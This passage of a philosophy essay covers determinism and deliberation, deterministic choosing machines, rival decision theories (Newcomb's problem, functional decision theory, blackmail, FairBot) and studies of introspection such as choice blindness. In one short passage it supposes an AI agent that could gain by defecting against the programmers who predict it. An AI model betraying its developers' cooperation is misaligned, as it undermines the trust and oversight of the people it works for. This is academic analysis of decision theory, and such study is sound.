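Yishai Cohen challenged these conditions in 2018 with an agent who believes that others are deterministically manipulating whatever she does. He modelled his argument on Pereboom's about moral responsibility. Pereboom starts with neuroscientists who control a man's brain so that he reasons his way to a murder, and moves through more and more ordinary cases to a man whose upbringing and circumstances determine what he does. The first man does not seem responsible, and Pereboom argues that no difference between the cases would make the last one responsible. Cohen likewise argues that his agent cannot deliberate rationally, and that ordinary believers in determinism cannot either.

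Caruso takes what philosophers call a hard line and holds that the manipulated agent can deliberate rationally. He also argues that free will and rational deliberation require people to be the source of their actions in different ways.

Whether manipulation makes deliberation pointless depends on how it works. Suppose scientists make sure that a patient will take drug A by giving her an accurate leaflet and a strong interest in arithmetic. She can know roughly what they have done and still believe that she will take whichever drug she judges best. If they have instead arranged to move her hand to A whatever she concludes, and she knows it, deliberating is as pointless as it is with the two doors. In the first case she seems able to deliberate rationally, even though the scientists arranged her whole process of reasoning.

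Pereboom and Caruso both deny that people have the kind of free will needed to deserve blame or praise, yet both think determinists can deliberate rationally. Someone can therefore accept Pereboom's argument about responsibility without accepting Cohen's about deliberation.

### Machines that compare options

Computer scientists have described deterministic machines that do much of what these philosophers have in mind. In McCarthy (2002), in *Simple Deterministic Free Will*, John McCarthy, one of the founders of AI, divides the mechanism of choice into two parts. One part works out the available actions and their consequences, and the other picks the action with the consequences the agent prefers. In his notation, Result(a, s) is the situation that would follow if the agent did a in situation s. For two actions, the rule is:

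Choose(a₁, a₂, s) = a₁ if the agent prefers Result(a₁, s) to Result(a₂, s), and a₂ otherwise

His example is greedy John, who always prefers more money. One action would leave John with $2 million and the other with $1 million. The statements about what would follow from each action don't determine which one he will take, so on their own they allow either future. Adding the rule for choosing implies that he takes the $2 million. A deterministic agent has therefore used a theory that allows more than one future to decide what to do.

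McCarthy says chess programs have this simple kind of free will. He excludes a noughts and crosses program that looks up every position in a table, even if it plays exactly like one that considers its options. On his definition, the calculating chooser has simple free will, and so does the forgetful chooser, who compares consequences badly. The alphabetical chooser does not, and neither does the table user when she looks up a drug, though she may have compared consequences when she decided to rely on the table.

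He also suggests how to test for this in apes. An ape moves a lever left or right, and a prize then bounces off six baffles towards either the ape or a rival. Each baffle has two settings, so there are 2⁶ = 64 arrangements. If an ape practises on 32 of them and then succeeds on the other 32 without further trial and error, McCarthy thinks we can reasonably conclude that it can predict the bounces. But depending on the apparatus, an ape might pass by learning a shortcut, such as counting the baffles that point left.

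McCarthy's definition of free will leaves out praise, blame and awareness of having a choice, and he lets readers call this "imitation free will" if they prefer. His interest was mainly practical, and he argues that useful robots will need something like human free will, which people will have to design into them (McCarthy, 2000).

In his 2006 book *Good and Real*, Gary Drescher drew a similar distinction between situation-action machines, which have a fixed response to each kind of situation, and choice machines, which work out what would happen if they took each of several actions and take the one with the best expected result. He argued that choosing is a mechanical process of this second kind, so a machine can really choose even if its design and surroundings fix the result.

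Blum and Blum (2022) apply a related idea to a robot in Conway's Game of Life, a grid of cells that change by fixed rules. Everything in that world is determined, but because computation takes time, the robot doesn't know which option it will take until it finishes comparing them. They conclude that such a robot can rightly believe in its own free will, even though it lacks free will as people usually understand it.

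Yudkowsky (2010) points out in *Timeless Decision Theory* that an agent running a fixed algorithm on a fixed problem has only one logically possible decision, yet must imagine making others to reach it. The calculating chooser imagines taking B and gives it 60, although his algorithm and figures could never lead him to take B. He doesn't contradict himself, because he doesn't know which of the imagined choices are impossible until he decides. This is close to Pereboom's openness condition. Yudkowsky adds that an agent who has guessed her decision still doesn't know it as long as further thought might change her mind.

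He also offers a diagnosis of why determinism seems to leave agents with nothing to do. People picture physics and the agent as two separate influences on a choice. If physics determines the choice, then

P(choice | physics) = P(choice | physics, agent) = 1

so the agent appears to contribute nothing. The mistake is to put the agent outside physics. The same equation holds for a calculator if we replace "agent" with "addition", yet nobody thinks that the calculator displays 12 without adding. When the patient compares the drugs, the comparison is one of the physical events that lead him to take A.

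Yudkowsky explains how a determined agent can weigh options it will never take. He does not specify exactly what the agent should suppose would happen if it took one. Decision theories differ on this, most sharply when someone else has predicted the choice.

### Whether knowing the mechanism displaces the reasons

Norman Malcolm argued in 1968 that a complete physiological explanation of human movements would leave no place for explanations by desires and intentions. Similarly, explaining a robot's behavior by its reasons can seem unnecessary once engineers know exactly how it works. Daniel Dennett disagreed with Malcolm, and distinguished three ways of predicting what something will do. From the physical stance, we use the laws of physics. From the design stance, we assume that the thing will work as its designer intended. From the intentional stance, we treat it as a rational agent and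 predict that it will act on the beliefs and desires it ought to have. All three can apply to the same chess computer, and even someone who has read its program may still find that the quickest way to predict its move is to work out the best one.

Edoardo Datteri, in another article in the same issue of the Croatian Journal of Philosophy, argues that the intentional stance combines two assumptions and that an observer can make one without the other. Suppose an observer thinks that a robot vacuum cleaner wants to recharge and that it believes its docking station is in the kitchen. The observer might assume that the robot will do whatever is most rational given that desire and belief, or might instead assume a fixed law that whenever the robot wants to recharge and believes the station is in a certain room, it turns towards that room. Either way, the observer would predict that the robot will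 head for the kitchen, but only the first prediction assumes that the robot is rational. An observer could even assume that the robot follows a law of bad reasoning, such as inferring "it is Friday" from "if it is Friday, it is laundry day" and "it is laundry day".

We can also say that a thermostat's behaviour suits the goal of keeping a room warm without supposing that it wants anything. Datteri uses this distinction to criticise research on how people see robots. In a widely used questionnaire, people are shown 34 scenes with a humanoid robot called iCub, and for each they choose between a mental description and a "mechanistic" one. For one scene, the choices are that iCub "was trying to cheat" at cards or that it "was unbalanced for a moment". The questionnaire measures whether people credit iCub with a mind, but not whether they expect it to act rationally.

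In 1995, György Gergely and colleagues repeatedly showed 12-month-old infants a ball that curved around an obstacle to reach its goal. They then removed the obstacle. The infants were more surprised when the ball took the same curved path than when it went straight, as if they had expected it to take the most sensible route.

Datteri also objects to the questionnaire's assumption that a mental description cannot be mechanistic. If we know every detail of a decision-making mechanism, and have reason to think it will consistently make the most rational decision according to some theory, our model of it is both mechanistic and rational. This claim is about how observers can describe a robot, and it doesn't settle whether the robot is rational. Dennett's stance doesn't settle that either, since he declines to define rationality, and the stance would work equally well for an agent that looked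 up its answers in a table and one that calculated the same answers.

If the rationality of a choice depends on the reasoning behind it, learning the mechanism can either weaken or strengthen an explanation in terms of reasons. Someone who sees the alphabetical chooser take A might suppose that he wanted the higher chance of a cure, but would have to drop that explanation on learning that he chose by name. Learning that the calculating chooser's brain had registered the two probabilities, subtracted for side effects and compared the totals would give the observer more evidence that this chooser acted for reasons.

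## Choices that others predict by reading the agent's design

In the drug examples, a patient's way of choosing affects her results only through the drug she takes and the time she spends deciding. Her way of choosing can matter far more if someone predicts her choice and acts on the prediction before she chooses. The physicist William Newcomb devised the best-known problem of this kind, and the philosopher Robert Nozick published it in 1969.

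A player faces two boxes. Box A is transparent and contains $1,000. Box B is opaque and contains either $1,000,000 or nothing. She may take both boxes or only B. Earlier, a predictor studied her and put the million in B if he expected her to take only B. If he expected her to take both, he left B empty. He has now gone away, and he is right 90% of the time, whichever choice a player makes. If we treat dollars as utility, the average winnings are:

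Only B: 0.9 × $1,000,000 + 0.1 × $0 = $900,000

Both: 0.9 × $1,000 + 0.1 × $1,001,000 = $101,000

By the time she chooses, the money is already in box B or it isn't, and either way she gets $1,000 more by taking both boxes.

| | B is full | B is empty |
|---|---|---|
| Take only B | $1,000,000 | $0 |
| Take both | $1,001,000 | $1,000 |

People who take only B win more on average as long as the predictor is right more than 50.05% of the time. Such a predictor could also exist in reality. In *Toward Idealized Decision Theory*, Soares and Fallenstein (2014) imagine an artificial agent whose programmers can predict with 90% accuracy whether it will cooperate with them. Suppose that each side gets 2 if both cooperate and 1 if both defect, and that if only one side defects, it gets 3 and the other gets 0. If the programmers do whatever they expect the agent to do, an agent that cooperates averages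 1.8 and one that defects averages 1.2. Yet whatever the programmers have already decided, the agent would get 1 more by defecting.

### The case for each choice

Causal decision theorists think an agent should take the act whose effects it expects to be best. Let q be the player's probability that B is full. Nothing she does now can change what is in the box, so q is the same for both options:

Only B: q × $1,000,000

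Both: q × $1,000,000 + $1,000

Taking both is therefore better whatever q is. If B had no back, a friend standing behind it would want the player to take both, whether she saw that B was full or empty.

Evidential decision theorists think an agent should choose the act it would be most pleased to learn it had chosen. If the player learned that she had taken only B, she could be 90% confident of getting a million, so they conclude that she should take only B. They add a taunt, usually worded as "If you're so smart, why ain't you rich?"

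In Newcomb's problem, a predictor puts $1 million in a box only if it expects the agent to refuse an extra $1,000. People who refuse tend to end up richer, which some take as evidence that refusing is rational. The philosopher James Joyce answered this argument in 1999 on behalf of Rachel, who takes the $1,000, against Irene, who refuses it. Rachel knows that she is the type who takes the money and that the predictor knows this too. She therefore never had a chance of getting the million, and $1,000 was the most she could get. She can wish she were Irene's type without endorsing Irene's choice, because she is wishing for Irene's options.

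Evidential decision theory also has awkward cases. Yudkowsky describes a gene that makes people likely to chew gum and also likely to die of throat abscesses. Chewing gum gives some protection against the abscesses. Among people with the gene, 89% of those who chew die, compared with 99% of those who don't. Among people without it, the figures are 8% and 11%. Chewers still die more often overall because most of them have the gene, so learning that one had decided to chew would be bad news. Someone who avoided gum for that reason would reduce her own chance of survival.

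Allan Gibbard and William Harper, who defended causal decision theory in 1978, held that cases like the gum case have the same structure as Newcomb's problem. Yudkowsky argues that they differ. A causal decision theorist who heard about Newcomb's problem before the predictor made its prediction would bind herself to take only box B, because that would cause the predictor to fill it. She would have no reason to bind herself to avoid gum, because that would not change whether she has the gene.

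### The hitchhiker

Derek Parfit's example of a stranded traveller is closer to ordinary life. The traveller's car has broken down in a desert, and he promises the only other driver a reward if she takes him home. He never does anything that would be worse for himself, and paying her once he is home would be worse for him. Because he is also a bad liar, she sees that he will not pay and leaves him there.

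In Yudkowsky's version, the rescue costs the driver $20 in food and petrol, and she wants $100 for it. If she is selfish, she will rescue only the people who would pay. She need not be rewarding irrationality or care about honesty to choose this way.

Yudkowsky and Soares (2017), in *Functional Decision Theory*, raise the payment to $1,000, set the loss from dying at $1,000,000 and let the driver detect lies with 99% accuracy. If she also misjudges honest travellers 1% of the time, the average losses are:

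Travellers who would pay: 0.99 × $1,000 + 0.01 × $1,000,000 = $10,990

Travellers who would not: 0.99 × $1,000,000 = $990,000

Causal decision theory can explain much of the trust between real people. A traveller who may need another lift has a good reason to pay, because his reputation will affect how later drivers treat him. The theories disagree only if paying would have no further benefits. Yudkowsky thinks such cases are common in a weak form, since people's faces and voices reveal some of their intentions, and a driver may respond to these as well as to reputation. He concedes that the example is not pure. The driver's decision depends partly on things other than what the traveller would do, since some honest people blush easily, and some people sincerely believe they will pay and then don't.

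### What the payoff depends on

Yudkowsky distinguishes problems by which facts about an agent can affect its payoff:

- **Action-determined:** only what the agent has actually done matters. The original choice between two drugs is an example.
- **Decision-determined:** what matters is the kind of choice the agent makes in this problem, even before it makes it. Newcomb's problem is an example, because the predictor responds to what the player is going to choose.
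- **Dependent on the algorithm:** the way the agent reaches its choice matters too. Nozick's original predictor left B empty if he expected the player to toss a coin, so someone who took only B after a coin toss did worse than someone who took only B after thinking about it.

If the predictor responds only to the choice itself, an agent that takes only B because it chooses alphabetically does exactly as well as one that takes only B after calculating.

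A record of past results may not show which kind of problem an agent faces. Suppose everyone who has tried vaccine A was ill for a week and everyone who has tried vaccine B was ill for a month. The result may depend only on the choice of vaccine. It could also be that everyone who tried B happened to have a gene that makes the illness worse, and that people without the gene would recover from B in a day. To classify the problem, we need to know the mechanism that produces the results.

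Yudkowsky then imagines Gloria, who knows the mechanism of any decision-determined problem she faces. She works out the average payoff for each kind of choice and picks the kind with the highest. In Newcomb's problem she expects $900,000 from taking only box B and $101,000 from taking both, so she takes only B. She doesn't believe that taking the box will make money appear in it. No other agent can do better than Gloria on average in these problems, because each kind of choice has the same expected payoff for everyone and she makes the best one. In action-determined problems she chooses as a causal decision theorist would.

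This success follows from how Yudkowsky defines Gloria and the problems, and he doesn't claim it proves she is more rational. He argues from what causal decision theorists would want for themselves. Suppose one of them, Reena, can make binding resolutions and knows that she will face some decision-determined problem, but not which one. By her own theory, her best resolution is to do whatever Gloria would do, though Gloria would do it without a resolution or a warning. Yudkowsky concludes that causal decision theory is "reflectively inconsistent" on these problems, meaning that people who follow it would choose to be agents who don't.

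### Money in plain sight

Gibbard and Harper tested this kind of reasoning with a harder variant, in which the player sees what is in B before deciding whether to take the other $1,000. In their story, a million people have taken part and 10,000 of them have found $1,000,000 in B. Only 100 of those took the extra $1,000. The others explain that they wouldn't be millionaires if they were the sort of people who would take it.

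Gibbard and Harper consider these millionaires irrational, since they can see that the million is theirs and still turn down another $1,000. Evidential decision theorists must agree, because once the player has seen what is in the box, her choice gives her no further evidence about it. Gibbard and Harper concluded that "irrationality will be richly rewarded" if someone predicts behaviour well and rewards predicted irrationality.

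Yudkowsky replies that his opponents are judging the choice by how absurd it seems on their own theory, instead of asking which way of choosing makes people rich. He compares this to valuing a "ritual of cognition" for its own sake. To show the danger, he describes Abby, who chooses normally unless she has exactly four options, in which case she takes the first in alphabetical order. This can lead her to take an 8% chance of $100 over a 90% chance of $10,000, and any other choice seems absurd to her. If she judged methods by whether their choices felt sensible, she would keep her own. She can discover its fault by comparing how well people who use different methods do.

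Gibbard and Harper also care about results, so the charge is not quite fair to them. They ask what will happen if this player, with this money in front of her, takes the extra $1,000, and they answer that she will be $1,000 richer. Yudkowsky asks what happens to people disposed to take it. Abby's fault is different, because her choice is worse even for someone already facing the four options.

Yudkowsky and Soares point out that refusing the visible $1,000 has the same structure as paying the driver. In both cases the agent gives up $1,000 it could keep, after already receiving a large benefit that it got only because someone predicted it would give up the money. Many people think the traveller should pay but the player should take both boxes. Yudkowsky and Soares suggest that the moral overtones of betraying a rescuer may explain the difference.

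### Functional decision theory and fair problems

Gloria works only for problems whose mechanism she fully knows. Yudkowsky and Soares offer a more general theory, called functional decision theory. Under this theory, an agent should choose as if it were setting the output of its decision procedure everywhere that procedure is run or predicted. They compare the agent and the predictor to two calculators on opposite sides of the world, both adding 6,288 and 1,048. Neither affects the other, but if both work, both display 7,336. Similarly, an accurate model of the agent will give the same answer as the agent.

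They present all three theories as ways of maximising expected utility, where a is an act and o is a possible outcome:

EU(a) = Σ P(o if a) × U(o)

The theories differ over how to work out the probability of an outcome o if the agent does a. Evidential decision theorists use the probability of o given that the agent does a. Causal decision theorists suppose that the act changes and hold fixed everything it does not cause. Functional decision theorists suppose that the output of the agent's procedure changes, along with everything that depends on that output, including accurate predictions. They therefore take only box B, but they also chew the gum, because a gene doesn't contain a model of anyone's decision.

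Yudkowsky and Soares also argue that causal decision theorists can act against their own beliefs. Suppose Death predicts perfectly whether a man will be in Damascus or Aleppo tomorrow, and will meet him there. The man, who values surviving at $1,000,000, can pay $1 for a truly random coin that Death cannot predict, which would give him a 50% chance of surviving. On causal decision theory, as they apply it, he evaluates each city as if Death's location did not depend on where he goes, so one of them always seems to offer at least a 50% chance without the coin. He therefore refuses the coin, although he knows that he will die without it. Many causal decision theorists deny that their theory goes wrong in such cases.

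Functional decision theory requires an agent to suppose that a procedure gives a different answer from the one it actually gives. If the procedure answers "both", supposing that it answers "only B" is like supposing that 6,288 and 1,048 don't add up to 7,336. Yudkowsky and Soares admit that nobody has a satisfactory account of what else would be true in that case, and this is the theory's main gap.

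Yudkowsky and Soares defend their theory mainly on the grounds that its followers do well in fair problems. A problem is fair, in their sense, if the agent's beliefs are accurate and the outcome depends only on what the agent does, or would do, in that problem. It would be unfair if a predictor scanned players' brains and punished those who believed in causal decision theory. Newcomb's problem is fair because the predictor rewards anyone who predictably takes only box B, whatever their reason. Yudkowsky and Soares say they have found no intuitively fair problem in which a rival theory does better.

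Yudkowsky and Soares have not managed to define fairness exactly. In their example of the difficulty, a predictor has a copy of Fiona, who follows functional decision theory, and punishes anyone who chooses as the copy does. The predictor looks only at choices, but Fiona always loses. The game seems rigged against her, yet they have no general rule for turning it into a game equally rigged against someone else, which would allow a proper comparison.

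Schwarz (2018), in *On Functional Decision Theory*, argues that causal decision theorists can dispute whether even Newcomb's problem is fair, because the player's winnings depend not only on her choice but also on the contents of box B, which she can't control. He sees no neutral definition of fairness on which functional decision theory always does best.

### Blackmail and the bomb

Yudkowsky and Soares describe a blackmailer who can cause $1,000,000 of damage and demands $1,000 to prevent it. She makes the threat only if she predicts that the victim will pay. If she wrongly predicts this for 0.09% of the people who would refuse, refusers lose $900 on average, while people who would pay always get the threat and lose $1,000. Functional decision theorists therefore refuse, even after receiving the threat. They would pay if she made this mistake for more than 0.1% of refusers.

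Schwarz finds this absurd. He considers a victim who can avoid ruin by paying $1 and is certain never to face such a situation again. People who refuse to pay are less likely to receive threats, but this victim has already received one, so not being blackmailed is no longer an option. Schwarz accepts that he can't prove this to his opponents from premises they share.

He also questions whether functional decision theorists do better. Among people who receive the threat, those who pay do far better than those who refuse. Refusers do better only if we also count the people who never receive the threat. One could also deter blackmailers by building an agent that follows causal decision theory but is vengeful enough to prefer ruin to giving in. Refusing is then the best act by the agent's own preferences.

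In another of Schwarz's examples, a man is deciding whether to have children. Having them would make him miserable, but he would rather have a miserable life than none. He has reason to think that his father faced the same choice and followed functional decision theory. If people who followed the theory chose not to have children, the man would probably not exist, so under the theory he should have them. Schwarz argues that in this case people who follow functional decision theory have worse lives than those who follow causal decision theory.

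The philosopher William MacAskill (2019) describes a similar case with higher stakes in *A Critique of Functional Decision Theory*. Someone must take one of two open boxes. Taking the box on the right costs $100. The box on the left contains a bomb that will burn her to death if she takes it. A long-dead predictor put the bomb there because he predicted that she would take the box on the right. His error rate was one in 10²⁴, and she is the last person in the universe, so nobody will react to what she does. According to functional decision theory, she should take the box with the bomb. MacAskill thinks any acceptable theory must respect a principle he calls Guaranteed Payoffs, under which someone who is certain what each option will bring should choose the best one.

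*Reframing LessWrong-style decision theory as "commitment theory"* (2026) makes the example more precise by specifying that the prediction is about what the person would do on seeing the bomb. Someone who would take the left box even after seeing a bomb in it finds one there only once in 10²⁴ times, and otherwise saves $100. If she values her life at less than $10²⁶, this is a better plan to make in advance than always paying the $100. But the plan's merits don't obviously give her a reason to carry it out once she sees the bomb.

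MacAskill reports a suggestion by Abram Demski that the relevant expected utility is the one calculated before the agent learns which situation it is in. MacAskill objects that someone who expected to prefer avocado sandwiches but has since found that she prefers hummus should obviously choose hummus. A commenter on his post replies that the best plan in advance was to choose whichever she turned out to like. This answers the sandwich example but not the bomb case, where the best advance plan does require a terrible choice.

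The bomb case might seem too improbable to matter, but the conflict can also arise half the time. Dai (2009), in *Towards a New Decision Theory*, discusses an agent with $100 and a fair coin. If the coin lands heads, someone asks the agent for the $100. If it lands tails, he gives the agent $10,000, but only if he predicts that it would have paid on heads. If his predictions are accurate, an agent that would pay ends up with an average of

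0.5 × $0 + 0.5 × $10,100 = $5,050

and an agent that would refuse ends up with $100. Yet on heads, the agent that pays hands over all its money and knows that it will get nothing back.

### Whether the predictor runs the same procedure

In a fair problem, an agent's reasoning should affect what it gets only through what it chooses. But functional decision theorists need to know how the predictor reasons, because they distinguish a prediction that depends on the agent's procedure from one that is only correlated with its choice. *Critiques of FDT Often Stem From Confusion About Newcomblike Problems* (2025), which defends the theory, argues that the player must take only B, assuming that her choice and the prediction depend on the same procedure. Much of the dispute is about when that assumption holds.

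MacAskill points out that most predictions don't involve running anything like the agent's procedure. For example, Scots might tend to take one box and English people two, and the predictor might know only where the player comes from. Functional decision theorists would then apparently have to treat the prediction as a mere correlation and take both boxes, even though people who take one still end up richer, which is a problem for a theory whose appeal rests on getting the million.

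There may be no fact about whether two systems run the same procedure. MacAskill imagines a foreign calculator that shows a minus sign only when ours doesn't. If the sign means the same thing there as it does here, the calculator is computing the negative of each sum. If people there use the sign for positive numbers, it is doing the same calculation as ours and writing the answer differently. The physical machine is the same in both cases. Anyone who judges a choice by its process has a version of this problem, but for a functional decision theorist, the right act depends on whether the two systems run the same procedure.

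### When more computing power hurts

In 2010 Gary Drescher proposed a version of Newcomb's problem known as "agent simulates predictor". It targets agents that are supposed to take only box B because they treat the prediction as depending on their choice. The predictor cannot simulate the agent in detail, but he understands its decision theory and knows how much computing power it has. The agent is powerful enough to simulate the predictor.

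1. The agent simulates the predictor and learns whether B is full.
2. It now regards the contents of B as a known fact that does not depend on its choice, so it takes both boxes.
3. The predictor, who understands the agent's design, can work out that it will reason in this way, and leaves B empty.
4. The agent's simulation correctly shows an empty box, and the agent gets $1,000.

A weaker agent with the same decision theory could not finish the simulation, so it would still treat the prediction as depending on its choice. It would take only box B and find the million in it.

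The extra computing does harm here even if it takes no time, because the predictor knows that the agent will not ignore the result. The problem also seems fair by Yudkowsky and Soares's informal test, since a powerful agent that predictably took only B in spite of its simulation would win the million. Such an agent would have to settle on its plan before working out what the predictor did, and it is hard to say in general how much an agent should work out first.

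### Programs that read each other

Programs can sometimes read each other's code. Suppose two programs do this before playing the game of cooperating and defecting described above. A simple approach is for each to cooperate only with an exact copy of itself, but then an extra space in one program's code is enough to prevent cooperation. If each program instead ran the other to see what it would do, neither would ever finish.

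In 2014 Mihaly Barasz, Paul Christiano and colleagues, including Yudkowsky, analysed a program called FairBot. It searches for a mathematical proof that its opponent will cooperate with it, cooperates if there is one and defects otherwise. It may seem that two FairBots would each wait for the other and both defect, but they cooperate:

1. Let P be the statement that two FairBots cooperate with each other.
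2. If P has a proof, both programs will find it and cooperate, so P will be true.
3. The programs' proof system can itself prove this, that is, it can prove "if P has a proof, then P is true".
4. By a theorem that the logician Martin Löb published in 1955, a system that can prove this about a statement can also prove the statement.
5. So P has a proof, and both programs cooperate.

The original analysis ignores limits on time, but Andrew Critch extended the result to programs with a large but limited search. The two programs need not share any code, as long as each can prove the relevant facts about the other. If the proof system is sound, no opponent can get FairBot to cooperate and then defect against it.

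With these programs, two opponents that always make the same choice can get different payoffs because they reach it differently. Suppose one program contains the single instruction "cooperate", and another cooperates only because the result of a huge calculation is even. Both always cooperate, but a FairBot with a limited search may be unable to prove this about the second program and so defect against it. The single-instruction program's cooperation is the easiest to prove even though it weighs no reasons, so FairBot is not rewarding good reasons.

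One weakness of FairBot is that it cooperates with a program that always cooperates, getting 2 when it could have got 3 by defecting. Barasz and colleagues designed another program, PrudentBot, that defects in this case but still cooperates with FairBot and with copies of itself.

### What to build and what to do

Soares and Fallenstein use the example of an AI agent that trades on the stock market to show that the best choice for an agent can differ from the choice it should be designed to make. A researcher who can predict the agent's behavior from its code could release a computer virus that would cost each of them at least $150 million, unless the agent pays $100 million to stop it. The researcher will release the virus only if he is confident that the agent will pay. According to causal decision theory, an agent that finds the virus already released should pay. But someone who applied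 the same theory when designing the agent would build one that refuses to pay, because the researcher would then not release the virus.

Soares and Fallenstein argue that an agent able to rewrite its own code would correct this only in part without help. Suppose the researcher copied the agent's original code some time ago and now uses the copy to predict whether the agent will rewrite itself to refuse. An agent that follows causal decision theory sees no benefit in the change, because nothing it does now can affect the prediction. A designer who wants it to refuse has to build that in from the start.

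Under one proposal, an agent should choose a policy, a rule that assigns an act to every possible observation, and then do what the best policy says for the observation it makes. A comment on Dai's post takes the idea further. The agent would ask what its creator would have written for this situation in a giant lookup table, given unlimited time to fill in the best response to every input. The agent might reason at great length to work out the entry, but its choice would be judged by the creator's table and the creator's aims when building the agent.

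MacAskill thinks that which agent to build and which act to choose are different questions. Causal decision theorists can assess acts, characters and decision procedures separately, each by its expected effects. They can then say that defecting is the right act but that it is right to be the sort of person who cooperates, much as Railton allowed that Juan's trip might be the wrong act even though Juan had the right character. The best procedure to build would depend on the machine and its surroundings, as it does in the theory of bounded optimality. If people burned functional decision theorists at the stake, for example, it would be better to build a different kind of agent. MacAskill expects the best procedure to be messier than any of the three decision theories.

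Yudkowsky and Soares reject this division. They find it strange that loving parents would want to hide the correct theory of rational choice from their daughter because she would do worse if she learned it. They reserve the word "rational" for procedures that the best theory of choice would support, and by causal decision theory's own standard, its followers should replace it before they meet a predictor. MacAskill can accept this and still use the theory as a standard for acts, just as a chess player can follow rules of thumb although checkmate decides the game.

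Suppose an engineer builds a robot that may need rescuing from a desert by drivers who can read its code. Yudkowsky and Soares can agree with causal decision theorists that she has good reason to make it pay them. The robot breaks down, a driver reads the code and brings it home, and it now has $1,000 that it could keep without further consequences. Yudkowsky and Soares think the engineer's reason to build a robot that pays is also the robot's reason to pay. A causal decision theorist thinks it was a reason only for the engineer, and that paying now does nothing for the robot unless she also made it care about keeping its word.

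## How well people's ways of deciding can be known

To judge a choice by the process behind it, an assessor has to find out what that process was. The obvious way is to ask the person who chose, but psychologists have found that people's answers can be sincere, confident and wrong. Suppose one patient says that he took drug A for its higher chance of a cure, and another admits that he went by the name. An assessor can use these answers to tell the two patients apart, but only if the answers are accurate.

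### Explaining a choice afterwards

Nisbett and Wilson (1977), in *Telling More Than We Can Know*, describe an experiment they presented to shoppers as a consumer survey. They asked 52 people which of four pairs of nylon stockings was the best quality. The pairs were identical, but people chose the one on the far right almost four times as often as the one on the far left. Nobody mentioned position when explaining their choice, and virtually everyone denied that it could have mattered when the interviewers asked about it directly.

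In another of their studies, 81 students memorised pairs of words. Students who had learned "ocean–moon" were more likely to answer "Tide" when later asked to name a detergent. Across eight such cues, the frequency of the expected answer rose from 10% to 20%. The students could still recall nearly all the word pairs but hardly ever gave them as a reason for their answers. They said instead that Tide was the best-known detergent, or that their mothers used it.

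Nisbett and Wilson concluded that people usually explain their choices by asking themselves what would plausibly cause such a choice, not by observing how they made it. Some of the best evidence came from a study in which students read a distressing scene from a novel, with or without a passage about a baby's messy crib. The passage did not measurably change the scene's emotional impact, but 86% of those who read it said it had increased the impact. Students who read the scene without the passage predicted almost the same effect. If people describe a process they went through just as others guess it would go, they are probably guessing too.

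On Nisbett and Wilson's theory, people will still be right about their reasons when the real cause is noticeable and plausible, as a drug's chance of working is. Nisbett and Wilson also looked for situations in which they expected people to be mistaken, although they admit that they were bad at predicting which influences would have an effect. Eliot Smith and Frederick Miller objected in 1978 that Nisbett and Wilson had never defined the processes people supposedly cannot report. They added that a reanalysis of one related study showed that people did have some access to these processes. *Telling Just What We Know* (2025) argues that philosophers and psychologists who use the stockings study to discredit introspection have misidentified what introspection is supposed to reveal.

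The stockings experiment can be interpreted in more than one way. Suppose a shopper says she chose the last pair because it felt softer. Its position may have made it seem softer, and she may then have chosen it for its softness. In that case she is right about her reason and wrong only about the stockings. Or she may have chosen the last pair out of habit and thought of softness only when the interviewer asked, in which case softness was not her reason. On the view that a choice is rational because of the reasoning behind it, this difference matters a great deal, but the experiment cannot show which of these happened.

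### Defending a choice one did not make

Nisbett and Wilson could show that a group's explanations were wrong, but not which individuals had made theirs up. Johansson, Hall and colleagues (2005), in *Failure to detect mismatches between intention and outcome*, used a card trick to identify such individuals. They showed 120 people pairs of photographs of women's faces and asked which was more attractive. After some of the choices, the experimenter slid the chosen photograph across the table and asked the participant to explain the choice. In three of the 15 rounds, he secretly handed over the other photograph.

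Participants noticed 46 of 354 swaps at the time, or 13%. Including everyone who claimed in a later interview to have noticed something raised the figure to no more than 26%. Swaps were no easier to spot when the two faces looked less alike. Johansson told the British Psychological Society's Research Digest that the interviews ruled out that people had noticed but were afraid to say so.

Johansson and colleagues call this choice blindness. Most participants explained why they preferred the face they had rejected, and some mentioned features that only the rejected face had. Someone who had chosen a blonde woman might say that he liked her dark hair. These people were confabulating, that is, sincerely giving reasons that could not have been theirs. Others revealed their original reason, for example by praising the smile of a woman who was not smiling. Independent raters found no difference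 in confidence, detail or emotion between explanations of swapped and unswapped choices.

Because the two sets of explanations are similar, an assessor should not believe an explanation merely because it is confident and detailed. The similarity doesn't establish the radical conclusion Johansson and colleagues mention, that confabulation may be normal and truthful explanations need to be proved, since a forged banknote can look exactly like a real one even if most banknotes are real.

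The effect extends beyond photographs to tastes and smells. Lars Hall and colleagues (2010) had shoppers taste two jams or smell two teas, secretly switched the samples, and asked the shoppers to explain their preference while trying their "choice" again. The shoppers detected no more than a third of the switches overall, and no more than half even when the flavours were as different as cinnamon-apple and bitter grapefruit. *This is the person you selected* (2014) applies the idea to eyewitnesses, and describes a criminal case in which nobody noticed a mix-up over an identification until a solicitor went through the tapes two years later. In most of these experiments little depended on the choice, whereas a patient who had spent a week deciding between two drugs would probably notice if a pharmacist handed her the wrong one.

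### Thinking aloud

In 1980, K. Anders Ericsson and Herbert Simon attributed the inaccurate reports that Nisbett and Wilson had found to the kind of report requested. On their theory, people can accurately say what they are attending to at the moment, such as the intermediate results of a sum. When people are asked about causes after a task is over, they often have to infer something they never attended to. The effect of position on the choice of stockings can be seen only by comparing many shoppers' choices, so no single shopper could have observed it.

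Ericsson and Simon recommended asking people to say their thoughts aloud during a task, without explaining them. If side effects count as a loss of 10, the calculating chooser might say "seventy-two, less two, seventy", and the forgetful chooser might say "eighty, sixty". A listener could tell that the forgetful chooser had left out the side effects, even though both took drug A.

Thinking aloud would be a much less useful method if speaking changed how people think. In 2011 Mark Fox, Ericsson and Ryan Best combined 94 studies with nearly 3,500 participants and found that thinking aloud had almost no effect on how well people performed. Asking people to describe or explain their thoughts, however, usually improved their performance. A researcher who asks people to justify every step may therefore be studying better reasoning than they normally do.

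Reports can leave a lot out even if performance stays the same, however, and people may have nothing to report about some of their thinking. In 1931 Norman Maier hung two cords from a ceiling, too far apart for anyone to hold one and reach the other, and asked people to tie them together. When someone was stuck, he casually brushed against one cord and set it swinging. Most then solved the problem within a minute by tying a weight to a cord and swinging it like a pendulum. Many said the idea had just come to them, and even after persistent questioning fewer than a third mentioned the hint. Maier gave some people a useless hint first, by twirling a weight on a cord. They all credited that hint and denied that the swinging cord had helped. Maier asked his questions afterwards, but thinking aloud might not have revealed much more if the solution came to people all at once. It might also reveal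 little about how the pharmacist sees immediately that a dose is wrong.

### Recording the search for information

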